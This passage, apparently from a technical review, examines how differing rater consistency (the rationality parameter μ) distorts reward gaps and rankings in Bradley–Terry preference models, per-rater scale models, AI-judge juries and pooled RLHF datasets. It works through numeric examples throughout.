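The third proposition explains most of the damage. Suppose a person picks a path whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Under the true reward function, this choice has a probability of 26.9% if the system assumes a μ of 1, 0.67% if it assumes 5, and 0.0045% if it assumes 10. At the highest value, one such mistake makes the system nearly rule out the true reward function. The second proposition is easiest to see at the extremes. If μ is zero, answers carry no information and the system keeps its prior beliefs. If μ is very high, each answer rules out every reward function that would make it a mistake.

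The first proposition doesn't hold in general, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the logit formula, which also depends on the rewards. Suppose a perfect chooser picks path A, which is truly better by 1. If the system assumes a μ of 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 73.1%. Another function that makes A better by 2 gives it 88.1%, so it fits the choice better. The case for a low μ is instead that it is cautious, because it leaves many reward functions plausible and the robot acts on their average.

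### Why a wrong value matters if it only changes the unit

A wrong μ is harmless if rewards can take any size and the prior doesn't favour one size over another. A system that assumed twice the true value would learn rewards half as large, and a robot that pursued them would behave in the same way. But in the gridworld, the squares of the four colour values had to sum to one, and the system considered 1,000 sets of values that met this condition. It couldn't shrink the rewards to account for mistakes, so it had to change their relative sizes.

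The same thing can happen with weights that sum to one. Suppose a rater has a μ of 1 and weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for politeness. The system is trained only on pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally polite, and the rater picks the more accurate answer 69% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.8. A system that assumes a μ of 2 solves 2w = 0.8 and gives accuracy a weight of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for politeness and reverses the rater's priorities. Comparisons that differed by one unit of politeness would expose the error, because the rater's choices would have log-odds of 0.2 where the system predicted 1.2. If the weights didn't have to sum to one, the system would fit both kinds of comparison with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, and accuracy would still count four times as much as politeness.

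Underestimating μ can cause the same reversal. If the true weight for accuracy were 0.3, the log-odds would be 0.3, and a system that assumed a μ of 0.5 would infer a weight of 0.6. The advice to err on the low side is only a rule of thumb, based on small samples in a few simulated environments. Even in those environments, underestimates made the inferred reward values less accurate, although the robot's behaviour barely got worse.

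Underestimating μ does more harm when the system also uses it to choose which type of feedback to request. In one simulation, the true μ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop signals and 10 for comparisons. A system that assumed 1 for all three treated them as equally reliable, though comparisons were by far the most reliable. Requesting the wrong type of feedback hurt this system more than misinterpreting the answers. When the system assumed 10 for every type and the true values were 1 or less, misinterpreting the answers mattered more.

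The best kind of feedback can depend on μ even when μ is the same for every kind. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later, and other researchers had built systems that followed this order. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative for consistent people and comparisons for noisy ones. A demonstrator chooses among a huge number of paths, and a noisy one will often pick a path that reveals little. A comparison can limit the choice to two paths that differ in a way the system needs to learn about.

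### Choosing whom to ask

A system can also choose between people. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume that several teachers share the same reward function and that the system knows each one's μ. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two items at random.
2. Calculate, for each teacher, how accurate the system's beliefs should be after hearing that teacher's answer.
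3. Put the question to the teacher with the best expected result.
4. Update the probability of every possible set of weights.

A teacher who sometimes confuses items of similar value is often more useful than one who always picks the better item, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap in value is. Without mistakes, the answers show only which item is better.

The information one answer gives about a gap is μ² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better item. For a gap of 1, this is 0.20 when μ is 1, 0.42 when μ is 2, 0.28 when μ is 4 and 0.02 when μ is 8. It peaks when μ × gap is about 2.4, where the teacher picks the better item 92% of the time.

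Barnett and colleagues tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations. Restaurants differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans, and the 21 teachers had μ values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the method learned the feature weights more accurately than always asking the most consistent teacher, picking a teacher at random, or always asking one with a μ of 1. The method began with consistent teachers, who quickly showed which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

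Barnett and colleagues also prove that the system's beliefs converge on the true weights as random questions accumulate, provided every teacher's μ is positive and finite. Both this proof and the value of noisy teachers depend on knowing μ, because without it the system can infer only the product of μ and the gap from teachers' mistakes. If the system assumes twice the true μ for every teacher, it converges on weights half the true size, as long as its prior allows them.

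Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have these values and suggest learning them alongside the reward. If several raters share a reward function, a system can learn their relative consistency from the comparisons. Liu and colleagues list later work by Freedman and colleagues (2026) as a method that picks annotators by expected usefulness, and say that many such methods assume a person's expertise is the same in every context.

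### One number for a whole person

Liu and colleagues object that a single rationality parameter, μ, can't describe someone who is much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. Suppose a doctor compares answers to medical and legal questions. Every pair has a true reward gap of 1, but the doctor's μ is 2 for medicine and 0.5 for law. A system that assumes a μ of 1 for both will learn gaps of 2 for medicine and 0.5 for law, even though the true gaps are equal.

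No single value of μ would correct this, because the four-to-one ratio would remain. Merging data from raters of unequal consistency creates the same kind of distortion, but here it comes from one person.

Some alternatives in the review let μ vary with the type of question or the rater's background. One method then chooses the question and the rater together, so it can send medical questions to doctors and legal ones to lawyers. Other researchers fit personalised reward models, in which people can differ in both what they value and how consistently they choose.

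Using a separate μ for each type of question creates the original problem again within one person. The doctor's legal answers could have lower log-odds because the doctor is less sure of the law or cares less about the differences between legal answers. To choose between these explanations, the analyst could assume that some feature, such as clarity, matters equally in both fields, much as Allison did for male and female biochemists. Calibrating the doctor in each field would avoid that assumption, but someone would first have to say how much better one legal answer is than another.

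## Estimating a consistency parameter for each rater

One rater's choices can't determine that rater's scale. Several raters who judge the same items can reveal their scales relative to one another, provided they all value the items alike. In models built on this idea, every rater k has a separate scale μ_k, but all raters share one score s_i for each item:

P(i over j by rater k) = σ(μ_k(s_i − s_j))

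This model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model if every μ_k is 1. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges that compare the answers of other language models.

### Why shared items reveal relative scale

The argument has four steps:

1. With enough comparisons, we know how often each rater picks i over j, and therefore the log-odds, μ_k(s_i − s_j).
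2. Take two raters and a pair of items with different scores. Dividing the second rater's log-odds by the first's cancels the gap and leaves μ_2/μ_1.
3. Every other pair must give the same ratio, because the raters share the scores.
4. Multiplying every score by some positive number and dividing every rater's scale by it changes no probability, so the common unit stays free.

Suppose two raters have compared answers A, B and C so often that we know their choice probabilities exactly.

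| Pair | First rater | Log-odds | Second rater | Log-odds | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 76.9% | 1.2 | 64.6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 69.0% | 0.8 | 59.9% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 88.1% | 2.0 | 73.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The second rater's scale is half the first's. If we set the first rater's scale to 1, the gaps are 1.2 between A and B and 0.8 between B and C. If we set it to 2, the second rater's scale is 1 and the gaps are 0.6 and 0.4. Both versions fit all six probabilities.

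This is the Swait–Louviere comparison applied to raters instead of datasets. As before, we can interpret the ratio as a difference in consistency only if we assume that the raters share the same scores.

The choices can contradict part of that assumption. If the ratio had been 0.5 for A and B but 0.9 for B and C, no pair of scales would have fitted both. With R raters and N items, separate scores for every rater take R(N − 1) parameters. The shared model takes only N − 1 gaps and R − 1 relative scales, so it imposes (R − 1)(N − 2) restrictions. Two raters and three items give one restriction to test, but with two items there are none, however many raters there are.

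### Exceptions to the theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that rescaling and shifting the scores are the only changes that leave every probability the same. If two sets of scores and scales fit equally well, the second set's scores are a·s_i + b and its scales are μ_k/a. To obtain a single answer, they make the scores sum to zero and the logarithms of the scales sum to zero, so the geometric mean of the scales is 1. The theorem needs three conditions:

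- At least two items must have different scores. If all the items are equally good, every rater picks each one half the time whatever their scale.
- Scales must be positive. Otherwise a could be negative, which would reverse the ranking and give every rater a negative scale without changing any probability.
- Raters must have pairs in common. Suppose one rater compares only A, B and C, while another compares only C, D and E. Doubling the second rater's scale and halving the gaps among C, D and E would change nothing, even though C connects the two sets of items. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every judge has some chance of comparing every pair.

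A rater with an estimated scale near zero can also make the confidence intervals numerically unstable. This happened with an AI judge in one of their datasets, so they left that judge out.

### Random answers and flipped answers

Other models assume that an unreliable rater sometimes gives an uninformative answer, which is the lapse model with a separate lapse rate for each rater. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) models rater r as following the Bradley–Terry model with probability q_r and guessing otherwise.

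An older model, Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, also gives each rater a reliability parameter. Xu and colleagues describe it as a model in which raters sometimes flip their answers, while Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, describe it as a mixture of a skilled rater and a random one. The two descriptions are compatible. If a rater would pick i with probability p but flips the answer with probability f, the result is

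(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = (1 − 2f)p + f

This is the same as guessing with probability 2f, so the models differ only when f exceeds 50% and the rater reverses most answers.

As with lapses, easy pairs distinguish guessing or flipping answers from a low scale. A rater with a scale of 0.5 and one who guesses 47% of the time (or flips 23.5% of answers) would both pick the better item 62.2% of the time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 8, the first would pick it 98.2% of the time and the second only 76.5%. Xu and colleagues prefer the scale model for AI judges, which they argue rarely behave adversarially but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. Guessing is more plausible for a crowd worker who clicks through without reading.

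The models also weight surprising answers differently. Suppose a rater has q_r = 0.8 and picks an item that should win 98% of the time. The method of Aczel and colleagues calculates an 89% chance that this was a real judgement and uses that as the answer's weight. If the same rater picks the other item, the weight is only 14%. The scale model uses the same μ_k for all of a rater's answers, so a surprising answer from a rater with a high μ_k can move the scores considerably.

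Aczel and colleagues tested their method on people's comparisons of 28 image-compression models, repeatedly resampling the raters and checking whether each method found the same winner as an official leaderboard. Their method did so 99.3% of the time, against 85.5% for Crowd-BT and 75.3% for a Bradley–Terry model without rater quality. Among raters who hadn't passed checks of their eyesight and screens, the figures were 61.4%, 32.4% and 23.6%. The methods hardly differed in how well they matched the leaderboard's whole order, each with a rank correlation of about 0.92 on the full dataset. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for a company that sells this kind of rating analysis and funded the data collection. They didn't test a model with a separate scale for each rater, so the results don't show which description of unreliable raters is better.

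### Ranking language models with unequal judges

Xu and colleagues first tested their model on simulated judges with different scales. They generated 500 datasets for each setting and counted how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores. Their model's intervals did so about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model's intervals did so less often, and their coverage fell as the number of comparisons grew, for example from 1,600 to 13,000 in the smallest setting, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

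These wrong scores can still give the right ranking. The simulations assigned nearly all comparisons to judges and pairs at random. With random assignment, the better of two models wins more often against the same opponents whichever judge is choosing, so the ordinary model would also rank them correctly with enough data. It would still misestimate the sizes of the gaps between scores and their unit. The ranking itself can be wrong when some judges see certain pairs more often than other judges do.

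On real data, Xu and colleagues had 10 AI judges compare answers from 20 early chat models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When each judge had its own scale, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all judges had the same scale. A correlation of 0.9955 is very close agreement, equivalent to swapping three pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking of 20, though this is only one set of models. Separate scales also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues call a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and second-placed Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with an interval of about ±0.21, so it is unclear which was better.

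They also report that separate scales narrowed the confidence intervals, from an average width of 0.278 to 0.264, and interpret this as greater precision. However, the two analyses measure scores in different units, and the intervals became wider relative to the range of scores. The distance from the best model to the worst was 1.31 with separate scales and 1.93 without, so the average interval covered 20% of the range with separate scales and 14% without. In a larger dataset of 45 models and 18 judges, the widths were 0.185 with separate scales and 0.211 without, or 10.1% and 9.5% of the range.

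In another test, the researchers used six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Giving each judge a separate scale raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison favours the judge-aware model, because the reference ranking came from fitting the same model to all the data. The estimated scales ranged from 0.046 to 3.511, and the two judges they had already identified as strong had the highest.

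A judge's scale can depend on the material. Llama-4-Scout had a scale of 0.09 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, while GLM-4.5-Air had 0.57 on the first and 0.12 on the second. Xu and colleagues also tried letting each judge's scale vary with question length. Some judges had higher scales on long questions and others had lower ones, but no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

The judges ran at a sampling temperature of zero, which leaves almost no randomness in their verdicts. A low scale here therefore means that a judge's verdicts across many prompts didn't follow the shared scores closely, not that the judge changed its verdict on repeated runs. The cause could be poor judgement, unrecorded features of the answers or different standards.

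### Juries of small models

Qian and colleagues developed a similar model, BT-σ, for juries of AI judges. Their σ_k is 1/μ_k, so a larger value means a less reliable judge. They fitted the model to the probability each judge assigned to each verdict, averaged over the two possible orders of the texts, rather than to the verdicts alone.

Eight small open models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles (SummEval) and six possible replies in each of 60 conversations (Topical-Chat). The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores.

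| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, verdicts only | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Bradley–Terry, probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ, verdicts only | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| BT-σ, probabilities | 0.505 | 0.599 |

Estimating a scale for each judge improved the correlation by 0.01 to 0.03. On SummEval, Crowd-BT scored 0.484, almost the same as BT-σ with verdicts only, so the full BT-σ beat Crowd-BT because it used probabilities, not because of how it models unreliable judges.

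The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, did about as well as the whole jury on SummEval (0.504) and better on Topical-Chat (0.637 with verdicts only), but identifying it as the best required human scores, which BT-σ doesn't use. The estimated μ_k gives some guidance, since it correlated with the judges' individual accuracy at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat.

Qian and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges with fewer cycles had higher values of μ_k, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93 across the eight judges. But when a model uses probabilities, μ_k also reflects how extreme those probabilities are. If one judge's log-odds were twice another's, both would rank the texts identically, but the first judge's μ_k would be twice as large.

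### Clinicians who disagree

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used separate scales for human experts whose disagreements they wanted to keep. Their dataset, MENTAT, tests language models on decisions in mental healthcare. For 57 questions about triage and documentation, clinicians rated five possible answers from 0 to 100 according to how valid they were. Eight clinicians provided 657 sets of ratings, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences. They then fitted

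P(i over j by clinician a) = σ(γ_a + μ_a(s_i − s_j))

The slope μ_a is the clinician's scale, and the offset γ_a is meant to capture other habits, such as favouring few answers. However, the offset makes the probability depend on which answer the analyst lists first. With an offset of 1 and two equally good answers, the formula gives a 73.1% probability that the clinician prefers whichever answer is listed first.

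Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, since some are stricter than others about what counts as a good answer. They therefore keep every slope between 0.5 and 2 and add a penalty for slopes far from 1. No clinician's slope can be more than four times another's, and no clinician's answers are ignored entirely.

They checked where the model ranked the answer that each question's writer considered best. It was always among the top three, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked it last at least once. They acknowledge that this measure isn't ideal, and some of the people who wrote the questions also rated them.

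The published preference probabilities use only the scores, so they apply to a clinician with a slope of 1 and no offset. The penalty that pulls slopes towards 1 therefore also sets the scale of the scores, which determines how decisive the experts appear.

### The consistent dissenter

Assuming shared scores causes trouble when a rater consistently holds a minority view. Suppose ten raters compare answers A, B and C. Seven have utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for the three answers, and the other three have utilities of 0, 1 and −1. All ten have a true scale of 1, and each would change their choice on a repeated question 33% of the time on average.

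Fitting shared scores and a separate scale for each rater gives gaps of 0.62 between A and B and 1.29 between B and C. With the majority's scale set to 1, the minority's is 0.60. An analyst would conclude that the three raters in the minority are 40% less consistent than the others, although the two groups are equally consistent.

Discounting them also changes the result. When the ten raters' true utilities are averaged, A's lead over B is 0.31 times B's lead over C. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates this ratio at 0.30, but the model with separate scales estimates it at 0.48, so the correction for unreliable raters has amplified the majority's preference for A.

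A rater who preferred C to B and B to A would fare worse. The scale model would push their μ_k towards zero, and the guessing model would do the same to their q_r. A model that allows more than half of a rater's answers to be flipped could treat this rater as reliable but with reversed answers, and count their votes for C as evidence for A.

These calculations don't depend on which group is right. If A is a long, inaccurate answer and the seven raters are biased toward long answers, the model will give them the higher scale. If all ten raters shared that bias, the model would fit perfectly.

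### Telling dissent from noise

An analyst can detect the three dissenters by comparing their choices with the model's predictions.

| | Minority's actual choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 26.9% | 59.2% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 68.4% |
| A over C | 73.1% | 75.9% |
| Average flip rate | 33% | 43% |

A noisy rater's choices move towards 50%, but noise alone can't make someone reliably prefer B when the shared scores favour A. Dissenters also contradict themselves on repeated questions less often than their estimated scale implies. To test for disagreement formally, the analyst compares the shared-score model with one that gives each rater separate scores. With ten raters and three items, there are (10 − 1)(3 − 2) = 9 restrictions, and the 5% critical value is 16.9. If every rater judged each pair ten times and chose in exactly the expected proportions, the test statistic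 would be about 23. Lapses can also make the shared model fail, so the analyst should check which pairs cause the misfit. With only a few comparisons per rater, none of these checks would have much power.

Qian and colleagues reply that BT-σ measures internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority, so it can give more weight to a consistent judge in the minority. This can happen if that judge's log-odds are so much larger than the others' that they pull the shared scores towards its own ranking, but it isn't true in general. The three dissenters are as internally consistent as everyone else and still get a scale of 0.60, because the model assesses consistency only by comparing a rater's choices with the shared scores. The strong correlation between μ_k and cycles shows that, in these juries, the judges with more cycles also fitted the shared ranking less well.

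Xu and colleagues make a narrower claim. They define a judge's scale as sensitivity to differences in the learned scores, not objective correctness, and suggest using low values to identify judges for further investigation. Aczel and colleagues found that some raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. They describe this as systematic disagreement with the majority, yet count the low quality scores their model gave these raters as a success. They also support the model by citing the correlation between quality scores and agreement with the final ranking, which was 0.55 for screened raters and 0.72 for unscreened ones. But a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority would contribute to that correlation just as a careless rater would.

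Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove a bias that most judges share. They call this a fundamental limit of working without correct answers, since a consistent, biased majority looks the same as a correct one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their method and recommend panels drawn from several families of models, which helps only if the families have different biases. A more direct check is to include pairs for which the better answer is known, such as an accurate answer and a longer version with errors added.

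Giving each rater separate scores would avoid discounting dissenters, but it would also remove the shared gaps between scores that made the raters' relative scales identifiable. Hess and Rose described this problem for models in which scale and taste both vary between people.

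## How pooling raters and datasets distorts reward gaps

Developers fit most reward models to comparisons from many people, and often from several datasets, as if everyone chose with the same scale μ. If everyone did, pooling would affect only the unit of reward. When scales differ, the learned rewards depend on which raters judged which pairs, and the model can rank answers in the wrong order even when most raters chose correctly on every pair.

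Large differences in scale are plausible. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set how much closer one bar was, so each person's μ can be estimated directly from their choices. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. Judging angles depends on eyesight as well as care, so raters of AI answers may differ more or less.

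### Different pools judge different pairs

Suppose a careful pool of raters compares answers A and B, while a careless pool compares B and C.

| Pair | Pool | True gap | μ | Picks the better answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Careful | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 2 |
| B over C | Careless | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 1 |

B's true lead over C is twice A's lead over B, but the reward model estimates it as half of A's lead over B. The model fits both choice rates perfectly, so a larger model or more comparisons of the same pairs would not reveal the mistake. Comparing A with C would reveal it, because the model predicts log-odds of 3 for that pair, whereas the careful pool would produce log-odds of 6 and the careless pool 1.5.

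Merging a coding dataset labelled by specialists with a general one labelled by crowd workers can easily distort reward gaps, because each dataset may have its own scale. Machine-written comparisons can add another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider datasets in which one generator writes all the preferred answers and a second independently writes all the rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data exactly, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first generator's probability of writing it to the second's. If the first generator writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the second writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, the learned gap between A and B is ln 6, or 1.79, which reflects how often the two generators write each answer rather than how strongly anyone prefers A.

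### One pool of careful and careless raters

Now suppose a single pool of raters judges every pair, half with a μ of 2 and half with a μ of 0.5. The pooled choice rate is the average of the two groups' rates.

| True gap | Careful half | Careless half | Pooled | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 1.79 | 0.89 |
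| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 2.28 | 0.76 |

A gap of 3 looks only about twice as large as a gap of 1. For very small gaps, the pool behaves like a rater with the average μ of 1.25. For large gaps, the careful raters pick the better answer nearly every time, so a further increase changes only the careless raters' choices. The last column therefore falls towards 0.5.

The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this pattern because it requires log-odds to add across pairs. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, the pooled log-odds for those two pairs add up to about 2.9, but the log-odds of A over C are only 2.28. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives gaps of 0.99 and 1.61. This fit ranks the answers correctly, but it makes B's lead over C 1.6 times A's lead over B instead of twice as large.

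### Helpfulness from one pool, harmlessness from another

Developers often collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *ENCORE* (2025) describes a reward model that gives each answer several scores and combines them into a single reward, using weights that add up to one.

Suppose the developer gives helpfulness and harmlessness a weight of 0.5 each. Answer A is 1 unit more helpful than B, and B is 2 units more harmless, so B should win by 0.5. If the helpfulness raters have a μ of 2 and the harmlessness raters have a μ of 0.5, the learned rewards put A ahead by 2 units on helpfulness and B ahead by only 1 unit on harmlessness, so A wins by 0.5.

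Ratios of weights are safe within one dataset because μ cancels out. They aren't safe here:

(μ_help × w_help) / (μ_harm × w_harm) = 4 × (w_help / w_harm)

Harmlessness counts for a quarter of what the developer intended relative to helpfulness.

Differences in rater consistency matter even if helpfulness and harmlessness have no common unit, and so no true trade-off to distort. A developer who adjusts the weights until the trained model behaves well also corrects for the difference in scale without knowing it, but those weights suit only the raters who supplied the data. If the developer later hires harmlessness raters who are twice as consistent, the same weights will give harmlessness twice as much influence.

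*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that combining untransformed helpfulness and harmlessness rewards usually made the model worse than the starting model on one of the two. Unequal scales could contribute to this, but simple addition could cause it even with equal scales, because a large gain on one goal can offset a loss on the other. To fix this, the paper transforms each reward before adding them, so that an answer must do well on both.

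### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Xing constructed an example in which most raters choose correctly on every pair, but the fitted ranking is wrong. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters are much more consistent when they compare B with C than when they compare either with A.

| Pair | True gap | μ | Log-odds | Picks the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
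| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting scores must reproduce each answer's total number of wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 120 times, B 128 times and C 52 times. B has the most wins because it beats C reliably, so it gets the highest fitted score, 1.11, compared with 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

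Xing derives the result for small log-odds of ε, ε and 5ε. Write x and y for the scores of A and B, and fix C at zero. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, with σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, so matching the wins gives two equations:

2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε

Their solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, which puts B above A.

The scales in this example differ by a factor of ten, but a reversal doesn't always need such a large difference. Suppose A's two comparisons share one scale and the comparison of B with C has a higher one. By the same approximation, the ranking reverses when the ratio of the higher scale to the lower exceeds

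1 + 3 × (gap between A and B) / (gap between B and C)

If the two gaps are equal, the ratio must exceed 4. If A's lead over B is only a tenth of B's lead over C, a ratio just above 1.3 is enough. Rankings between answers of similar quality are therefore the most vulnerable.

Xing attributes the unequal scales to limited attention rather than to different pools of raters. A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than the other answer, but raters who don't notice the error will split almost evenly between the two. The mathematics is the same if a different pool judges each pair.

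### The cycle condition

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce every log-odds exactly if, and only if, the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. One half of the proof is immediate, because the differences between scores always cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

For the other half, we fix one answer's score at zero and give every other answer the sum of the log-odds along any path to it from the first. If the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero, all paths to the same answer give the same sum, so the scores are consistent.

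Scores can fit a set of reward gaps exactly only if the gaps sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In Xing's example the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can fit. For the pool of careful and careless raters, the sum is about 0.6. When different pools judged A against B and B against C, those comparisons formed no cycle, so the condition could not fail and the distortion went unnoticed.

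Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores fit exactly, the model minimises the average KL divergence between the actual and fitted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often raters compare it. The learned rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to collect. If raters in Xing's example compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, but chose exactly as before, the model would score A 0.09 higher than B.

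The cycle condition isn't a test for unequal scales, because raters with equal scales but different values can also fail it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies that case and gives an example in which two-thirds of choices favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. Differences in scale alone can't create such a cycle of majorities, because careless raters with the same preferences still pick the better answer more than half the time. Raters who all favour concise answers can pass the condition, because their bias adds a fixed amount to each answer's score.

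Dong and colleagues also show that a more capable reward model doesn't remove the problem. A crude model may not distinguish two answers, so the contradiction between them never arises. A model that distinguishes them fits individual comparisons better but has more cycles to reconcile, and the unavoidable loss grows with the square of the cycle sums.

### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 votes between pairs of 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing removed ties (31% of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models have 31 free parameters, so the 74 log-odds can deviate from them in 43 independent ways.

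Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total (in squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes). Because some cyclic remainder would appear by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were true, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted model. The remainder averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them, so the observed 4.2% is unlikely to be sampling noise (p = 0.008).

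The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100 (p = 0.046 and 0.008). It weakened when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06) and stopped being significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. No single group of three models stood out.

Xing says the finding is consistent with limited attention but isn't unique evidence for it. Combining votes from many prompts and people could also create cycles, and the platform chose which models to pair. The misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling noise, so the test gives no reason to think the overall ranking of models is badly wrong. But it doesn't rule out large distortions between groups of models that share few comparisons, since these distortions may not create cycles.

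### How much label noise differs between datasets

Estimates of label noise in public preference datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, software that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
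| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues evaluate answers one at a time, so these figures are not rates of mistaken comparisons. HH-RLHF, a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, has just over 160,000 pairs according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The 321,600 samples therefore appear to be the two answers from each pair, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Each label depends on the other answer in the pair, so a bad answer can be "chosen" and a good one "rejected". A classifier that sees only one answer will therefore disagree with many of these labels even if every rater chose correctly. If it did no better than guessing, it would disagree with about half of them, which is close to the figure for SHP, a dataset from the discussion site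 Reddit.

The three datasets with low figures contain ratings of individual answers, which don't have this problem. The gap between 6% and 39% may therefore reflect the type of label more than how careful the raters were.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) added noise to four datasets by reversing 30% of the labels, then trained reward models on the result. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. If a rater would pick the better answer 88.1% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels lowers this to 65.2%, and the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.63. The better answer still has the higher reward, so accuracy hardly changes while the reward gap shrinks by about two-thirds.

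Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect differences in scale. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), which trains reward models on a mixture of four datasets, likewise notes that accuracy doesn't reflect the degree of preference.

In the label-reversal experiment, predictions collapsed towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF and for votes from Chatbot Arena than for the other datasets. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise to begin with. But they found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair, and smaller true reward gaps would have the same effect as noisier raters.

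Having someone else relabel the data doesn't avoid this confusion. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger AI model relabel a random 5% of a dataset to estimate its noise rate. Careful people often disagree about close pairs, so a dataset full of close pairs will still look noisy. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, even though every label came from the Bradley–Terry model.

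Developers can also lower a dataset's apparent noise without making any rater more careful. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes removing pairs with close scores because their labels tend to be noisy. This may help training, but it changes the mix of reward gaps in the dataset, and therefore any noise rate later calculated from it.

### What distorted gaps do in training

Under the KL penalty that Liu and colleagues describe, a larger learned gap moves the trained model further from its starting point. For example, two subjects might each have a better and a worse answer, with a true reward gap of 1 between them. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and τ is 0.5.

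| Raters | Learned gap | Trained model gives the better answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, μ = 2 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| Careless, μ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.11 |

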